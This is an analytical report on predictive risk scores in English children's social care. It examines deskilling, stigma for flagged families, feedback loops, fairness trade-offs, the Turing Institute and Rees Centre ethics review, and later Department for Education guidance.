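Munro recommended a radical cut in central government prescription, including an end to fixed timescales for assessments, and better training for social workers. According to the government announcement *Independent review into child protection says free professionals from central government control*, she also wanted experienced social workers to keep doing frontline work after becoming managers, so that their skills would not be lost. In its response, the UK Government (2011) accepted the case for less prescription and more trust in skilled professionals.

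The review drew on visits, consultations and a survey with about 550 responses. These are good evidence of how practitioners experienced the system, but nobody had measured their judgment before and after the number of rules grew.

A risk score gives a social worker an estimate and leaves the decision to her, unlike the prescription that Munro criticised, such as fixed timescales for finishing work. A score becomes more like prescription if managers attach rules to it, or if a council asks staff to record more so that the model has better data. In early help, where English records are weakest, a council that wanted better predictions might end up giving family support workers more forms to fill in.

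### How a score might support learning

Some new workers need help with analysis. A research report for the Department for Education says that practitioners are good at gathering information about families but find it hard to analyse. It also describes growing agreement that standardised tools should support professional judgment. In *Decision Making in Child and Family Welfare*, Gillingham, Harnett and colleagues (2017) interviewed 30 practitioners at three non-government agencies in Queensland. The practitioners used a range of tools and frameworks and found them supportive, so Gillingham's earlier criticism does not apply to every tool in every setting. However, workers can feel supported by a tool without learning anything from it.

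If a new worker's estimates are less accurate than an experienced colleague's, she should give a sound score more weight than her colleague does. Suppose her average squared error is three times the score's, and her colleague's is the same as the score's. By the formula given earlier, the best weight on the score is 0.75 for her and 0.5 for her colleague. The Allegheny juniors' closer alignment with the score could therefore have been sensible. It would be worrying if they still relied on the score as heavily after several years, because they should give it less weight as their skill grows.

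The time that scores saved in Douglas County would hardly allow for more home visits, which is another benefit people hope for. The saving was 5 per cent, or 36 seconds on a 12-minute discussion, so even a team with 20 referrals in a day would gain only 12 minutes.

A score could also prompt workers to reconsider their judgment, as it did twice in the Douglas County recordings. A new worker could learn from disagreeing with the score if a supervisor asked her to explain why. But she can't tell from the score whether she was right. If she changes her mind to match it, she may learn to predict the model's scores rather than what happens to families. She would probably learn more from hearing what later happened to the children in the cases she closed.

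AI note-takers could also contribute to deskilling by taking over some of the writing. To write up a visit, a social worker has to decide what mattered, and she may notice a contradiction in a parent's story as she does so. If software drafts the note, she checks the software's selection instead, though she may also gain time for supervision or another visit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews with users of these tools are at most indirect evidence about deskilling, because they can't show whether anyone's judgment has changed and because risk scores don't take over any writing.

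### Testing skill over time

There is little research on how tools affect social workers' decisions, let alone their skill. A recent review, *Which Factors in a Child Welfare Worker's Environment Influence Their Decision-Making About Neglect?*, found only three studies of how assessment tools influenced decisions about neglect and could draw no clear conclusions from them. The Larimer and Douglas County trials don't settle whether scores affect workers' skill, because the same staff worked both with and without the score and neither county had a group of workers who never saw one. Larimer's researchers could still check whether teams' decisions about households without scores got worse as the trial went on.

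If social workers come to depend on a risk tool, their judgment should suffer when it is removed. Queensland's removal of the SDM family risk form would probably reveal little about this, because Gillingham found that workers had never used the form to decide anything. *Structured Decision Management needs to be abolished*, an Australian radio report from The Wire, says that the state abolished SDM after research found that it disadvantaged Indigenous families. That seems too broad, because a Queensland Child Safety policy still covers three SDM tools, though not the family risk form.

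A better study would follow new social workers from their first day. Half would see scores in their daily work and half would not, and every six months both groups would judge the same invented cases without scores. If the group with scores improved less, that would suggest the scores had slowed learning.

Researchers already have some of the tools they need to assess social workers' judgment. *Development of a methodology for measuring the quality of statutory social workers' complex decision-making* describes a reliable way to rate decisions in adult social care before and after a change in practice. The method assesses whether workers appear to have considered key legal principles, so a child protection version would also need to assess how they judged risk. Kleipoedszus found that novices, competent practitioners and experts evaluated risk differently in written cases, which suggests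 that such cases can reveal differences linked to experience.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, the study would need roughly 15.7 / d² workers in each group, or about 98 for a moderate difference of 0.4. If half of them left within two years, as happens in some American agencies, the researchers would have to recruit nearly 200 for each group. They would also need to test people who were about to leave, because if struggling workers were more likely to leave the group without scores, that group would look more skilled, and the scores would wrongly appear to have reduced skill in the other group.

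## Stigma and the families who are flagged

A risk flag can harm a family even when the social worker who sees it makes the right decision. The harm people mention most often is stigma, the loss of standing that comes from being judged by a discrediting label. If a teacher reads that software rates a girl as likely to be exploited and then treats her as trouble, the teacher is stigmatising her whether or not the prediction is accurate. The stigma also depends on what the flag predicts. The University of Bristol post describes flags for families at risk of debt, homelessness or ill health as well as for future mistreatment of children, and most parents would mind a flag for mistreatment far more than the others.

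### What the family has to know

Suppose software flags the family of an eight-year-old boy with bruises. His record now labels the household high-risk, so a duty worker who would otherwise have phoned his mother visits unannounced. The mother may start to think of herself as a bad parent. She may also stop taking the boy to the doctor because she is afraid of what the staff will write down.

| Harm | Does the family have to know about the flag? |
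|---|---|
| Being labelled | No, but somebody else must be able to see it |
| Being treated differently by professionals | No, only the professional has to know |
| Coming to see oneself through the label | Not necessarily, because a parent can sense from the way staff treat her that they think she is a risk |
| Avoiding services | No, fear of being flagged is enough, even in a family that no software has flagged |

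Keeping flags secret prevents very little of the harm of being flagged, and it stops parents from objecting to mistakes. For *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) interviewed 12 Black parents in New York whom the city's child welfare agency had used a predictive model to class as high-risk. They could not see the decisions based on the model, but they described "feeling" the classification in the services they had to accept and in their dealings with caseworkers. Some of what they felt may not have come from the model, since caseworkers can be wary of any family under investigation.

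### Contested records and damaged trust

In their ethics review for the Turing Institute and the Rees Centre, Leslie and colleagues mention stigma mainly as an effect of false positives, along with stress, wasted time and loss of privacy. They also warn against using some inputs that do help predict harm, such as a parent's own childhood in foster care. The parent did not choose it, and counting it against her can add to the family's stigma. They never define stigma, and because they tie it so closely to error, they say little about families whom the software flags correctly.

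A former social worker told the review team that a high score can badly upset the relationship between the social worker and the family if it leads to an unwarranted investigation or keeps a case open longer than necessary. Parents may then lose trust in the whole system and not ask for help when they need it. This is one person's opinion, but the point about prolonged cases is easy to overlook. Even if the flag was right at the start, it can do damage later if the family's problems have eased and the worker hesitates to close the case with a score of 19 on file.

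The review team also held a workshop with ten family members who had experience of children's social care. One of their main concerns was inaccurate and disputed information in their records. They also said they felt pressure to give positive feedback about services to keep receiving others. A council's records may therefore make families look more satisfied with its help than they are. The families doubted that the care system was ready for these tools, given its current culture, skills and resources. Ten people can't represent all families, but they can identify problems in the records that a data team would struggle to find.

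*Red flags!*, a study of British parents, gives examples of how a record can mislead. It draws partly on interviews with 23 parents who had used family services, half of whom had been the subject of a child protection referral. One mother, Diane, faced a section 47 enquiry after her child's records showed missed medical appointments. The hospital had cancelled them, but nobody had written that down. A social work report on another family described the boy as being outside with no shoes and his coat open, but left out that he was on a trampoline.

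Lenna's daughter spent 18 months in care before it emerged that professionals had made serious mistakes. The daughter's record still includes the original allegation but doesn't mention the mistakes. Lenna pictured a new mental health nurse looking up the family before meeting them and seeing "red flags, red flags, child protection register". Five of the parents had formally asked for copies of their files, but none had received everything.

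These are the parents' own accounts, and the agencies might describe some of the events differently. The accounts are also mostly about linked records and alerts, not predictive scores. But a model that used Diane's records would count the missed appointments as the social workers did, and a worker looking at the score would be less likely to spot the mistake.

### What American families and staff feared

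*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of how affected communities see these tools. According to a summary of the same title by Toi Āria, one of the organisations involved, 83 people took part in workshops in the United States in 2018. They included families involved with child welfare, staff of child welfare agencies and service providers.

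Distrust of the existing system was a major reason participants were uncomfortable with algorithms, and a more accurate model would do little to reduce that distrust. A mother who thinks the agency removes children unfairly has no reason to welcome a tool that helps it choose which families to visit. Three of the five researchers had worked on Allegheny County's tool, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the objections.

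Participants also worried that the models predict failure from a family's deficits and leave out its strengths. Leslie and colleagues quote the study's warning that this could risk "anchoring workers to a disproportionately negative view of the situation". A database may record a mother's eviction and her drink-driving charge but not the grandmother who looks after the children every weekend. One English council told the review team that its social workers had asked for families' strengths to be added to a tool that listed risk factors.

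The field studies give this worry only limited support so far. Douglas County's teams usually explained away high scores they disagreed with, and Larimer County's teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores. But those studies recorded decisions about whether to investigate, and a negative first impression might have more effect on how a worker speaks to a mother during a home visit. Allegheny hides the score from the investigators who visit families, but an English social worker may well have seen the flag before a visit, so the concern may matter more in England.

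### A survey of British parents

For *Data linkage for early intervention in the UK* (Edwards, Gillies and Gorin, 2021), the research organisation NatCen surveyed 843 British parents of children under 16 about data linkage, which means joining up the records that different services hold on a family. NatCen drew the parents from a panel designed to represent the population and surveyed them online and by telephone. The questions covered what parents knew about linkage, which reasons for it they accepted and which services they trusted to do it. Some questions used short examples, such as a social worker deciding whether a family needed further investigation.

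More than 80 per cent of the parents surveyed accepted linking records to find families who might need support or children at risk of abuse. But only about half trusted children's social work teams to link records so that services could target families, and 47 per cent trusted council education services to do so. Among Black parents, 28 per cent trusted the police to do so and 24 per cent trusted the immigration services. Sixty per cent of all parents said agencies should ask permission first.

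The gap between principle and trust may exist partly because many parents expect the software to flag somebody else. In focus groups and interviews, Edwards, Gillies and Gorin found that parents distinguished between parents like "us" and "other" parents. Their paper, *Do parents trust how data about their family is linked together?*, quotes a coordinator in a voluntary organisation who was not worried at all, reasoning that people with nothing to hide have no problem. That view is comfortable for someone who does not expect to be flagged, and it implies that a flagged family has something to hide.

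Parents in the groups that services are more likely to target had more doubts.

| Group | Linked records are not always accurate | Linkage leads to discrimination against some families | Linkage can put families off using services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black parents | 79% | 57% | 62% |
| Lone parents | 63% | 52% | 52% |
| Parents aged 18 to 29 | 57% | 60% | Not given |
| Households of five or more | 62% | Not given | 54% |

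These groups were small. The sample seems to have included only about 42 Black parents, so the 57 per cent has a margin of error of around 15 points either way. For lone parents the margin is about 10 points. It is fairly safe to conclude that most Black parents doubted the accuracy of the records, but not that they were more likely than younger parents to expect discrimination. The survey also dates from 2020 and asked about linkage, so it is only an indirect guide to what parents think of risk scores.

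Edwards and colleagues describe some of the experiences behind the doubts. One mother found that her child's school had recorded the child's medical condition as possible abuse by her. The school said it had destroyed the file when the child moved to secondary school, but she did not believe this and was "terrified" of what another referral might lead to. Two Black parents in professional jobs feared that staff would read racial stereotypes into facts about their families, and one was more worried for her children than for herself.

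### Families who stay away

Avoidance could be the most widespread of the four harms, because it can affect families who have never been flagged. Suppose a council area has 40,000 families and a tool flags 500 of them. If news of the tool led one family in a hundred to put off seeing a doctor or asking for help, that would be 400 families, most of whom the tool would never have flagged.

There is some evidence that this happens, but none on how often. *Red flags!* reports that in the national survey, fewer than 35 per cent of parents were confident that they would not avoid a service that joined up information about their family. Many of the rest may have been unsure rather than planning to stay away, and people do not always do what they tell a survey. Among the 23 parents interviewed about using services, five mothers had already avoided one. Two had held back from going to hospital, one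 had not sought mental health support that she needed, and another had taken her child out of school to teach at home. A mother who supported other parents said that online forums were full of warnings not to ask for help.

The researchers recruited these parents through advertisements, voluntary organisations and word of mouth, which probably attracted people with bad experiences, so five out of 23 can't be used as an estimate for parents in general. The Larimer trial doesn't provide an estimate either, because any fear of the tool would have affected families in both groups.

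Avoidance can also distort the score. A family that stops using services creates fewer records, so a model that counts contacts may rate it as safer just when fewer adults are seeing the child. If a mother cancels appointments, the model may instead rate the family as riskier, because missed appointments look like neglect.

### How one flag can lead to another

A flag can also make the next flag more likely. Leslie and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends preventive support based partly on a family's past contact with public services. When the family accepts the support, its record of contact grows. The model treats the extra contact as a sign of greater need and recommends more support, even if nothing about the children has changed.

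The size of the effect depends on two numbers. Let c be the number of extra recorded contacts that follow, on average, from each extra point on a family's score, and r the number of points that each contact adds to the next score. If an error raises the score by e points, and c × r is less than 1, repeated rounds will eventually raise it by

total rise = e / (1 − c × r)

Suppose a wrongly matched record adds 2 points to a family's score. If each point leads to half a contact and each contact adds 0.8 points, then each point leads to 0.4 further points, and the total rise is about 3.3 points. If each point led to one or more further points, the score would keep rising until it reached the top of the scale. These values are invented, and there seem to be no published figures for any English tool. Old records may lose weight with time, which would slow or stop the rise.

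Allegheny County's developers tried to limit this feedback loop by having the model predict whether a child will be placed outside the home. The call screeners who see the score do not decide on placements, so it is harder for the score to bring about the outcome it predicts. Some feedback remains, because the model's inputs include a family's earlier contact with child welfare. If the county investigates a family because of a high score and finds it safe, that family still has one more investigation in its history than an identical family that was not investigated.

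Poorer families are more exposed to this loop. Public authorities mostly hold records on people with low incomes, who rely more on their services, while a couple who pay for private counselling leave no record in the council's database. Leslie and colleagues point out that a model trained on such data may rate poor families as riskier and overlook children in better-off homes. Wider disparities are not inevitable, as the narrowing racial gap in Allegheny's investigations shows, but a council would have to check for them. It would help if staff recorded what prompted each contact, so that developers could leave out those that began with a flag.

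### An offer of help

In the mildest use of a flag, a family support worker offers a mother help, she is free to refuse it, and nothing else follows. Participants in the American workshops considered a similar case. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) reports that they approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they saw telling a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed as a threat, and a figure of 4 in 5 as a bigger threat. They wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool.

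This puts the worker in a difficult position, because 81 per cent of the British parents in the survey wanted the government to publicise its linking of families' records and explain how it uses the information. A council can be open about its system in general without workers telling families their risk scores. But if the mother asks why the worker has come to her and not to her neighbour, the worker has to mention the flag to answer honestly.

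The offer may also feel less voluntary than it is. A mother who thinks a refusal will go on her file may accept a parenting course out of fear. But a flag can also bring help that families want. Several of the parents Washington interviewed said being flagged had moved them up the queue for public housing. They might not have chosen the label, but it helped them get something valuable. In these cases, the harm of stigma has to be weighed against the help, and if the help is poor or never arrives, the family is stigmatized for little or no benefit.

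### A correct flag

Families can be stigmatised even by accurate information. One mother told Edwards and colleagues about her teenage son, who was receiving support after his parents' difficult divorce. A relative who was a teacher had mentioned having a list of pupils involved with social services, and the mother did not want her son "to get a label" at school. An entry for him on such a list would have been accurate, but she feared that teachers would expect him to be difficult in class, which his receiving support did not justify.

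A correct flag can justify some differences in treatment but not others. If a father is violent, social workers should visit more often and trust his reassurances less, because his children's safety matters much more than his embarrassment. But his violence doesn't justify a teacher expecting less of his daughter, or a nurse doubting his wife's account of an unrelated illness. Flags often attach to a household, so people who have done nothing wrong can share the label with the person who has.

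Most children with Douglas County's top risk score stay at home. Even if the score predicts risk accurately, a worker who treats every family with that score as about to lose its children will usually be wrong.

### A flag that nobody acts on

It is hard to say that anyone has stigmatised a family if a flag appears in a database, nobody opens the file and the flag is deleted a year later. The family has still lost privacy, though not standing, because the council used their data without their knowledge, and they might reasonably resent that.

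A duty worker may rightly ignore a flag, but it usually stays on the record, and the next person to open that record will see the flag and may not see her reasons. Parents in *Red flags!* described this happening with older kinds of record. One said that a social worker had "dredged up" her troubled teenage years from 25 years earlier. An ignored flag can still harm a family when someone else reads it, so how long it stays on file and how many people can open the file may matter as much to the family as whether the first worker acted on it.

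### What a score adds to an existing label

Defenders of risk scores can reply that children's services labelled families long before anyone used a model. Referrals, child protection plans and thick case files are all labels, and they are common. Research cited in *Red flags!* found that services had received a referral for one in three children born in England since 2011, and Chouldechova cites an estimate that 37 per cent of American children experience an investigation by the age of 18. Nearly all the harm that British parents described to Edwards and her colleagues came from ordinary records, alerts and judgments, and would have happened without a predictive model.

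The reply is a good one when somebody has already reported the family. In those cases, a score might even reduce stigma if it gives less weight to an alarming old entry than a worker would. In the western American county, scores seem to have spared some low-risk families an investigation.

But a score is harder for a family to dispute than a case history. Diane could answer the entry about missed appointments by pointing out that the hospital had cancelled them. She could not answer a score of 17 in the same way, because it combines hundreds of facts and correcting one might not change it. A parent also has no evidence to disprove a prediction, because it is about something that has not happened. And a score is easier to pass on than a file. A school that would never read forty pages of case notes can take in a flag at a glance, without the explanations the notes might contain.

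A risk score adds the most stigma when the family has no history with children's services. Such families are more likely to be found in early help, where a score can flag parents nobody has complained about. The flag may be the first record suggesting that their children are at risk.

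## The Turing Institute and Rees Centre review and the conditions for responsible use

Even with clean data and trained staff, a council could be wrong to score families at all. The ethics review that Leslie and colleagues published in January 2020 is the fullest attempt in England to decide when scoring is justified. What Works for Children's Social Care, which also ran the English pilots of predictive models, commissioned it from the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and the Rees Centre (a research group at Oxford University). The Department for Education paid for it.

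What Works had announced its pilots before the review began, and critics disliked that order. In Professional Social Work's *Plan to trial 'big data' analytics in social care sparks ethics debate* (2019), Sue White, a professor of social work, said the ethical debate had to come first and could not be "tacked on". Kathy Evans, who led the charity Children England, wanted an inquiry like the Warnock inquiry of the 1980s into fertility treatment. A Hackney council document had alarmed her because it showed that people whose data went into the council's predictive work would not be told and could not opt out.

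What Works asked whether it is ethical to use machine learning in children's social care and, if so, how and in what circumstances. The researchers reviewed the literature and compared eight social work codes with eleven statements on AI ethics. In July 2019 they held a roundtable with 31 people from government, councils, universities, non-profits and companies. In December they and the Family Rights Group organised a workshop with ten family members who had experience of children's social care. The families also discussed and revised the draft recommendations, but publication was a month away, which left little time to change the direction of the work. These methods are good for finding out what people worry about, but they can't measure how common a problem is.

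The researchers split the commission into three questions: "Should we be doing this?", "Can we do this right?" and "What is to be done?" The answer to the first can be no even if a model's developers have done everything right.

### The standard the researchers used

Leslie and colleagues drew four values from the social work and AI codes to judge whether councils should use these tools: respect for each person's dignity, honest and inclusive connection with others, care for everyone's wellbeing, and protection of social justice. They derived practical principles from these values, including that social care should empower families and be open about its decisions. They also drafted a pledge for social workers, data scientists, officials and citizens. Those who adopt it promise to improve or stop using any tool that isn't helping.

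The values are so broad that both supporters and opponents of risk scores could accept them, with supporters arguing that a score protects children and opponents arguing that it offends their parents' dignity. The framework is more useful when the researchers apply it to conditions in England, where they identify three reasons why even a well-built model might be unjustified.

### Austerity, readiness and inequality

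People at the roundtable feared that councils were turning to prediction because they were short of money and staff. Leslie and colleagues link this fear to New Public Management, a way of running public services through targets and measured outputs. They conclude that a tool is unjustifiable if it displaces relationships with families or helps managers avoid asking why so many families need support.

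This part of the argument has little evidence behind it. The researchers give no example of a council where a predictive tool replaced contact with families, and a council that buys a tool to save money might still use it well. Their argument about what happens after the prediction is stronger. If a tool flags 60 families and the council has 20 places with family support workers, 40 of those families get no place, and a more accurate model would not create more.

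The second reason is that councils may not be ready. The researchers drew on implementation science, which studies why new methods succeed in some organisations and fail in others. A tool is more likely to work if it fits what staff value and need, and if the organisation has supportive leaders and enough time and money to learn. The researchers cited a list of ten barriers to innovation in children's services, including poor data, overstretched staff and a fear of taking risks. They concluded that these conditions made it very difficult to use predictions about individuals responsibly.

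The review's 2020 judgment that councils were not ready was mostly an informed guess, because its list of barriers covered innovation of every kind and much of the research came from other services. Later evidence has supported it, including the poor results of the What Works pilots, the missing source code in Bristol and the gaps that the Local Government Association found in early help records. Councils can fix many of these problems, so their lack of readiness is a reason to delay using risk scores rather than to rule them out permanently.

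The third reason is inequality. Poor families are much more likely to be involved with children's services, and indicators of poverty help to predict the outcomes that councils record. An accurate model will therefore tend to give poor families higher scores, although these indicators predict maltreatment without necessarily causing it.

Developers can't adjust this away completely. Leslie and colleagues list six definitions of a fair model and warn that some are incompatible. The conflict follows from the formula for precision given earlier. With b as the base rate, s and f as the shares of children with and without the outcome whom the tool flags, and P as precision, the formula becomes

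f = s × [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − P) / P]

If the recorded outcome is more common in one group than in another, a tool with the same sensitivity and precision for both groups must have a different false positive rate for each. This would happen, for example, if the outcome were twice as common among children in a poorer area as in a richer one.

| | Poorer area | Richer area |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,000 | 1,000 |
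| Children with the outcome | 100 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 40% | 40% |
| Share of children without the outcome who are flagged | 10% | 4.7% |

A flag is equally reliable in both areas, so the tool looks fair to a social worker. But among children who would not have had the outcome, those in the poorer area are twice as likely to be flagged as those in the richer area, which looks unfair to their parents. The council could raise the cut-off in the poorer area, but it would then miss more of the children there who do have the outcome. The researchers want families and practitioners to help make this choice, which is sensible because it depends on values.

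However, they go too far when they argue that an effective model must reinforce existing inequality. The narrower racial gap in Allegheny County's investigations is a counterexample. It is fairer to compare a score's results with what workers would decide without it. But a council could improve on those decisions and still treat poor families unjustly, so the concern about inequality remains.

The researchers suggest that data scientists study why families need help and define success as better child development and family life. They are less worried about predictions that concern organisations, such as those from a tool built with Ofsted, the inspectorate, to help choose which independent fostering agencies to inspect. A mistake there sends an inspector to a well-run agency rather than a social worker to a family's home.

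Together, the three reasons make a good case against scoring individual families in a council with weak data and little help to offer, but they don't justify banning prediction everywhere.

### The scores that social workers ignored

At the roundtable, a public servant who had explored these tools reported that social workers did not use the risk scores. Conversations with staff and case audits showed that social workers most valued the extra information, such as a child's school attendance. The tool displayed this information in a way that helped them discuss it with families. Another public body had planned a tool to give managers an overview of the system, but changed the project to give social workers easier access to information. A developer of analytics tools said that councils were often excited at first simply to have everything in one place.

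The account of the ignored scores is second-hand, and the review does not name the tool or give numbers. It is still useful because the audits make it more than one person's impression, and it fits what researchers later saw in Douglas County, where teams usually explained away scores they disagreed with. The account is also plausible because a social worker can ask a mother why her son missed 15 days of school but has no comparable question to ask about a score of 17.

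Workers might have ignored scores that would have improved their decisions, and nobody at the roundtable reported checking whether they had.

### Keeping the judgment with the worker

For councils that do go ahead, Leslie and colleagues set conditions meant to ensure that people still make the decision. The tool should bring information together for the worker and not recommend an action. Larimer County's trial gives this some support, because its teams appear to have made better choices with a score that carried no instruction. Allegheny County's experience is less favourable, because its default rule seems to have narrowed the racial gap more than the score itself did. A council that avoids instructions protects its workers' discretion but may lose some consistency.

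The screen should also show which facts raised or lowered the score, how uncertain the result is and what the tool cannot do. The researchers prefer models that a person can follow, with few inputs, each of which always moves the score in the same direction. They criticise Allegheny's developers for rebuilding their model with methods that combine many decision trees, which are harder to explain, without properly justifying the choice. Douglas County's model gives each input a single weight, so it would meet the standard on direction, but its formula uses hundreds of predictors and is not easy to follow.

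Displaying the uncertainty isn't enough to make people use it. In Douglas County, people neglected the percentages on the screen. Access to the family's records may matter at least as much as an explanation, since that seems to be how Allegheny's call workers caught miscalculated scores. Explanations can also mislead, because a worker who sees that missed appointments raised a score may mistake them for the cause of the danger.

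Another condition is that tools should include a family's strengths as well as its risks, as one council's social workers had requested. This would give a fairer picture, but councils rarely record strengths. To add them, a council would have to collect more information about families it already watches closely, and the researchers warn that this information could be misused. Workers might also misread gaps. If nobody has filled in the box for supportive relatives, a worker might assume that a child has none, even if his grandmother looks after him at weekends. The American trials did not test a tool that showed strengths, so its effect on decisions is unknown.

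Staff should also learn how the tool fails before they rely on it. Leslie and colleagues want training to cover what the model predicts, the difference between correlation and cause, and common statistical mistakes, such as forgetting how rare an outcome is. In Douglas County, a trainer could show staff 20 past cases with the top score and then reveal that about 13 of the children had stayed at home. After the county's own training, one caseworker still explained a score by citing a record the model does not use. Training in the tool's errors might prevent such mistakes, but the county's study did not compare different kinds of training.

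The last condition is that users should be accountable for how they respond to the tool and for their overall performance. The researchers cite experiments in which people supervised automated systems more actively when they had to answer for the results. This condition is the riskiest because it could encourage defensive practice, which the researchers warn about elsewhere, and add to the kind of pressure that Allegheny's call screeners later described.

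Responsible use depends largely on which decisions workers have to explain. A manager could review a sample of all decisions, including those where the worker followed the score, and ask what evidence supported each one, rather than asking for an explanation only when a worker disagrees with a high score. Workers would then be as accountable for investigating a family only because of a wrong flag as they are for ignoring a correct flag.

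### The 2024 guidance

Four years after the review, the Department for Education published *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024), which takes councils through ten stages, from choosing a problem to retiring a tool. Councils are not legally bound to follow it. The department advises them to try prediction only if they have strong data systems and have already used simpler analysis well, such as tracking how demand has changed. It also tells them that evaluations have not shown machine learning to be effective at identifying risks to individual children, and links to the What Works pilots.

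The Department for Education's *Ethics triage self-assessment tool to identify risks* (2024), a companion document, is firmer. It lists questions for councils to answer before they build anything. It classes any tool that makes predictions about individual children or families as high risk and states, "we would advise against continuing". It puts tools that automatically refer children for assessment, without a professional looking at the evidence, in the same class. It says a council that continues anyway should arrange independent oversight and a rigorous independent evaluation before using the tool.

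That advice covers nearly every predictive tool described so far, including Bristol's NEET flag. Yet the main guidance uses as an example a tool that predicts which individual children are unlikely to be ready for school at five, so that the council can direct scarce resources to their families. The example explains whom to consult but does not mention that the department's own triage would advise against the project. A council that wanted to build such a tool could therefore find conflicting advice in the two documents.

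The Department for Education is more thorough about testing. It says councils should first run the tool on old records and check its accuracy for different demographic groups, then try it on live data without letting the results affect families. A council could use the second stage to ask social workers for their own predictions about the same children, a comparison that the What Works pilots lacked. But the department sets no minimum accuracy and leaves each council to choose its own threshold.

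The department also suggests showing workers the information that led to a score without the score itself, to reduce stigma. This fits the roundtable account. But if software brings up an old police report because the family's hidden score is high, the worker gets a selective picture and may not know that a model made the selection, in which case she can't allow for the model's errors. Showing the same kinds of information about every family would avoid this.

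Leeds and Stockport councils worked with the non-profit Social Finance on Family Context, a tool that did not use prediction. Practitioners had spent much of their time searching for information about families. They asked for a simple display showing when each service last had contact with a family, how recent the information was, and what period and area the search covered. These details would have helped the dashboard user in Snow's interviews who gave up on flags because the data behind them was out of date.

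Involving practitioners in the design also affects whether they use the tool. In the explainers that accompany the guidance, the Department for Education warns that councils may waste money on tools nobody uses if they don't consult frontline staff.

### The call for evidence and what became of the recommendations

The Department for Education then ran a call for evidence, *AI and Technology in Children's Social Care* (2026), from 9 March to 1 May 2026, to find out what councils were doing. Its definition of AI included systems that make predictions, but its examples were mostly assistants, chatbots and transcription tools. None of its 23 questions was specifically about predictive risk models. Three were about "single views", which show a worker one child's records from several services, such as schools, the police and hospitals.

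The department also asked councils which tools they had piloted and then dropped, and why. The answers could be valuable, because councils have little reason to publicise a failed project. But the department addressed the call to councils and other service providers, and families appeared only in a question about whether councils had consulted citizens. The department promised to publish the results and its response in summer 2026. In June, the call's web page, the Department for Education's *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026), listed the call as closed and included no response.

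The 2020 review ended with eight recommendations answering its third question. The table lists them beside later developments, some of which might have happened without the review.

| Recommendation in 2020 | Later development |
|---|---|
| Mandate responsible design and use at national level | The government issued non-statutory guidance |
| Connect practitioners and data scientists across councils | The government advised councils to consult others with similar tools |
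| Involve families throughout, with their consent | The guidance recommends designing tools with families but does not make their consent a condition |
| Fund research into whether services are ready | The Local Government Association surveyed councils' data and digital maturity |
| Find out how councils use data | The government still had "limited information" in March 2026 |
| Use data to study why families need help | The guidance steers most councils towards describing and explaining past events |
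| Focus on families' strengths and good outcomes | The guidance asks for evidence of better outcomes but does not mention families' strengths |
| Train staff to collect and analyse data well | The guidance asks developers to train the users of each tool |

Most of the progress has been in advice. The families at the workshop wanted national standards that councils must follow, and little has changed there. The government also lacks information on which councils use predictive tools, so it can't tell whether they are following its guidance.

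### The profession and the industry

When What Works announced its pilots in 2019, leading figures in the field were divided. Professional Social Work reported that Maris Stratulis, the national director of the British Association of Social Workers in England, saw significant ethical and consent issues. She was concerned about the growing role of profit-making companies and wanted the profession to focus on good relationships with families. Steve Walker, who ran children's services in Leeds, said that most directors could already identify the areas of greatest need without an algorithm. That is a fair objection to mapping need by neighbourhood, but knowing which areas have the greatest need does not help a duty worker choose between two families on the same street.

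Anne Longfield, then Children's Commissioner for England, backed the pilots as a way to test whether the technology could help services spot children earlier. Isabelle Trowler, the government's chief social worker for children and families, urged social workers to take a leading part in the ethical debate. All these reactions came before the pilots produced results.

The most detailed recent case for adopting AI comes from the response to the 2026 call for evidence by techUK, a trade association for more than 1,200 technology companies. Its members include firms that sell software to children's services and would gain from wider use. techUK argues that AI should support professional judgment and never replace it, and that the main uses so far are modest, such as searching and summarising case records. It also points out that in many cases where a child came to harm, agencies already held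 relevant information but did not share or combine it.

Munro's inquiry reports support that last point, which is a good reason to improve access to records. The wider case for adoption also has some merit, because a council that rejects every tool will still make the errors of unaided judgment, and the Larimer trial suggests that a score can reduce harm.

techUK's claim that the core technologies are "already available and proven" elsewhere is more persuasive for search and transcription than for risk scores, because prediction performed poorly in the English pilots. techUK accepts that historic data reflects how the care system has made decisions and is not an objective record of risk. It also says there is little evidence of AI's effects on children and families, and that most evaluations measure things like time saved.

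techUK opposes rules as strict as those for medical devices, which it says would raise costs and slow improvement. Instead, techUK recommends clearer guidance on data sharing and acceptable use, more skilled purchasing by councils, and regional projects to build up evidence. Its concern about cost is reasonable for a tool that helps a worker find last year's school report. It is less convincing for a tool that marks a family as high-risk, since the damage from a mistake is much greater and the government already recommends independent evaluation of such tools. The remaining disagreement is about whether evaluation should be compulsory.

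### The argument for a pause

In *Predictive AI in children's social care*, the family law barrister Baljinder Bath (2026) argues that guidance is not enough. She wants legislators to introduce stronger legal and procedural safeguards and better evaluation, and the article's subtitle is a call to pause before going further. Bath accepts that predictive tools could do good and that their promise to reduce paperwork is attractive. But she warns that careless design or use could cause "significant and often irreversible damage", particularly to marginalised groups.

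No English study has measured how often predictive tools cause damage of that kind, but a wrong flag could plausibly contribute to a child's removal. The promise of less paperwork is a better reason for adopting note-takers and search tools than for adopting risk scores, which saved Douglas County's teams very little time.

A pause would do harm if it kept a useful tool from children who needed it. For scores about individual families in England, that harm currently looks small, because no published trial has shown that they make children safer there. The harm would be much larger if the pause also stopped councils from linking records, since social workers at least seem to use the linked records. Parliament could limit a pause to predictions about individual families, and let a council resume once it had published its tool's error rates, passed an independent evaluation and given parents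 a way to challenge a flag.
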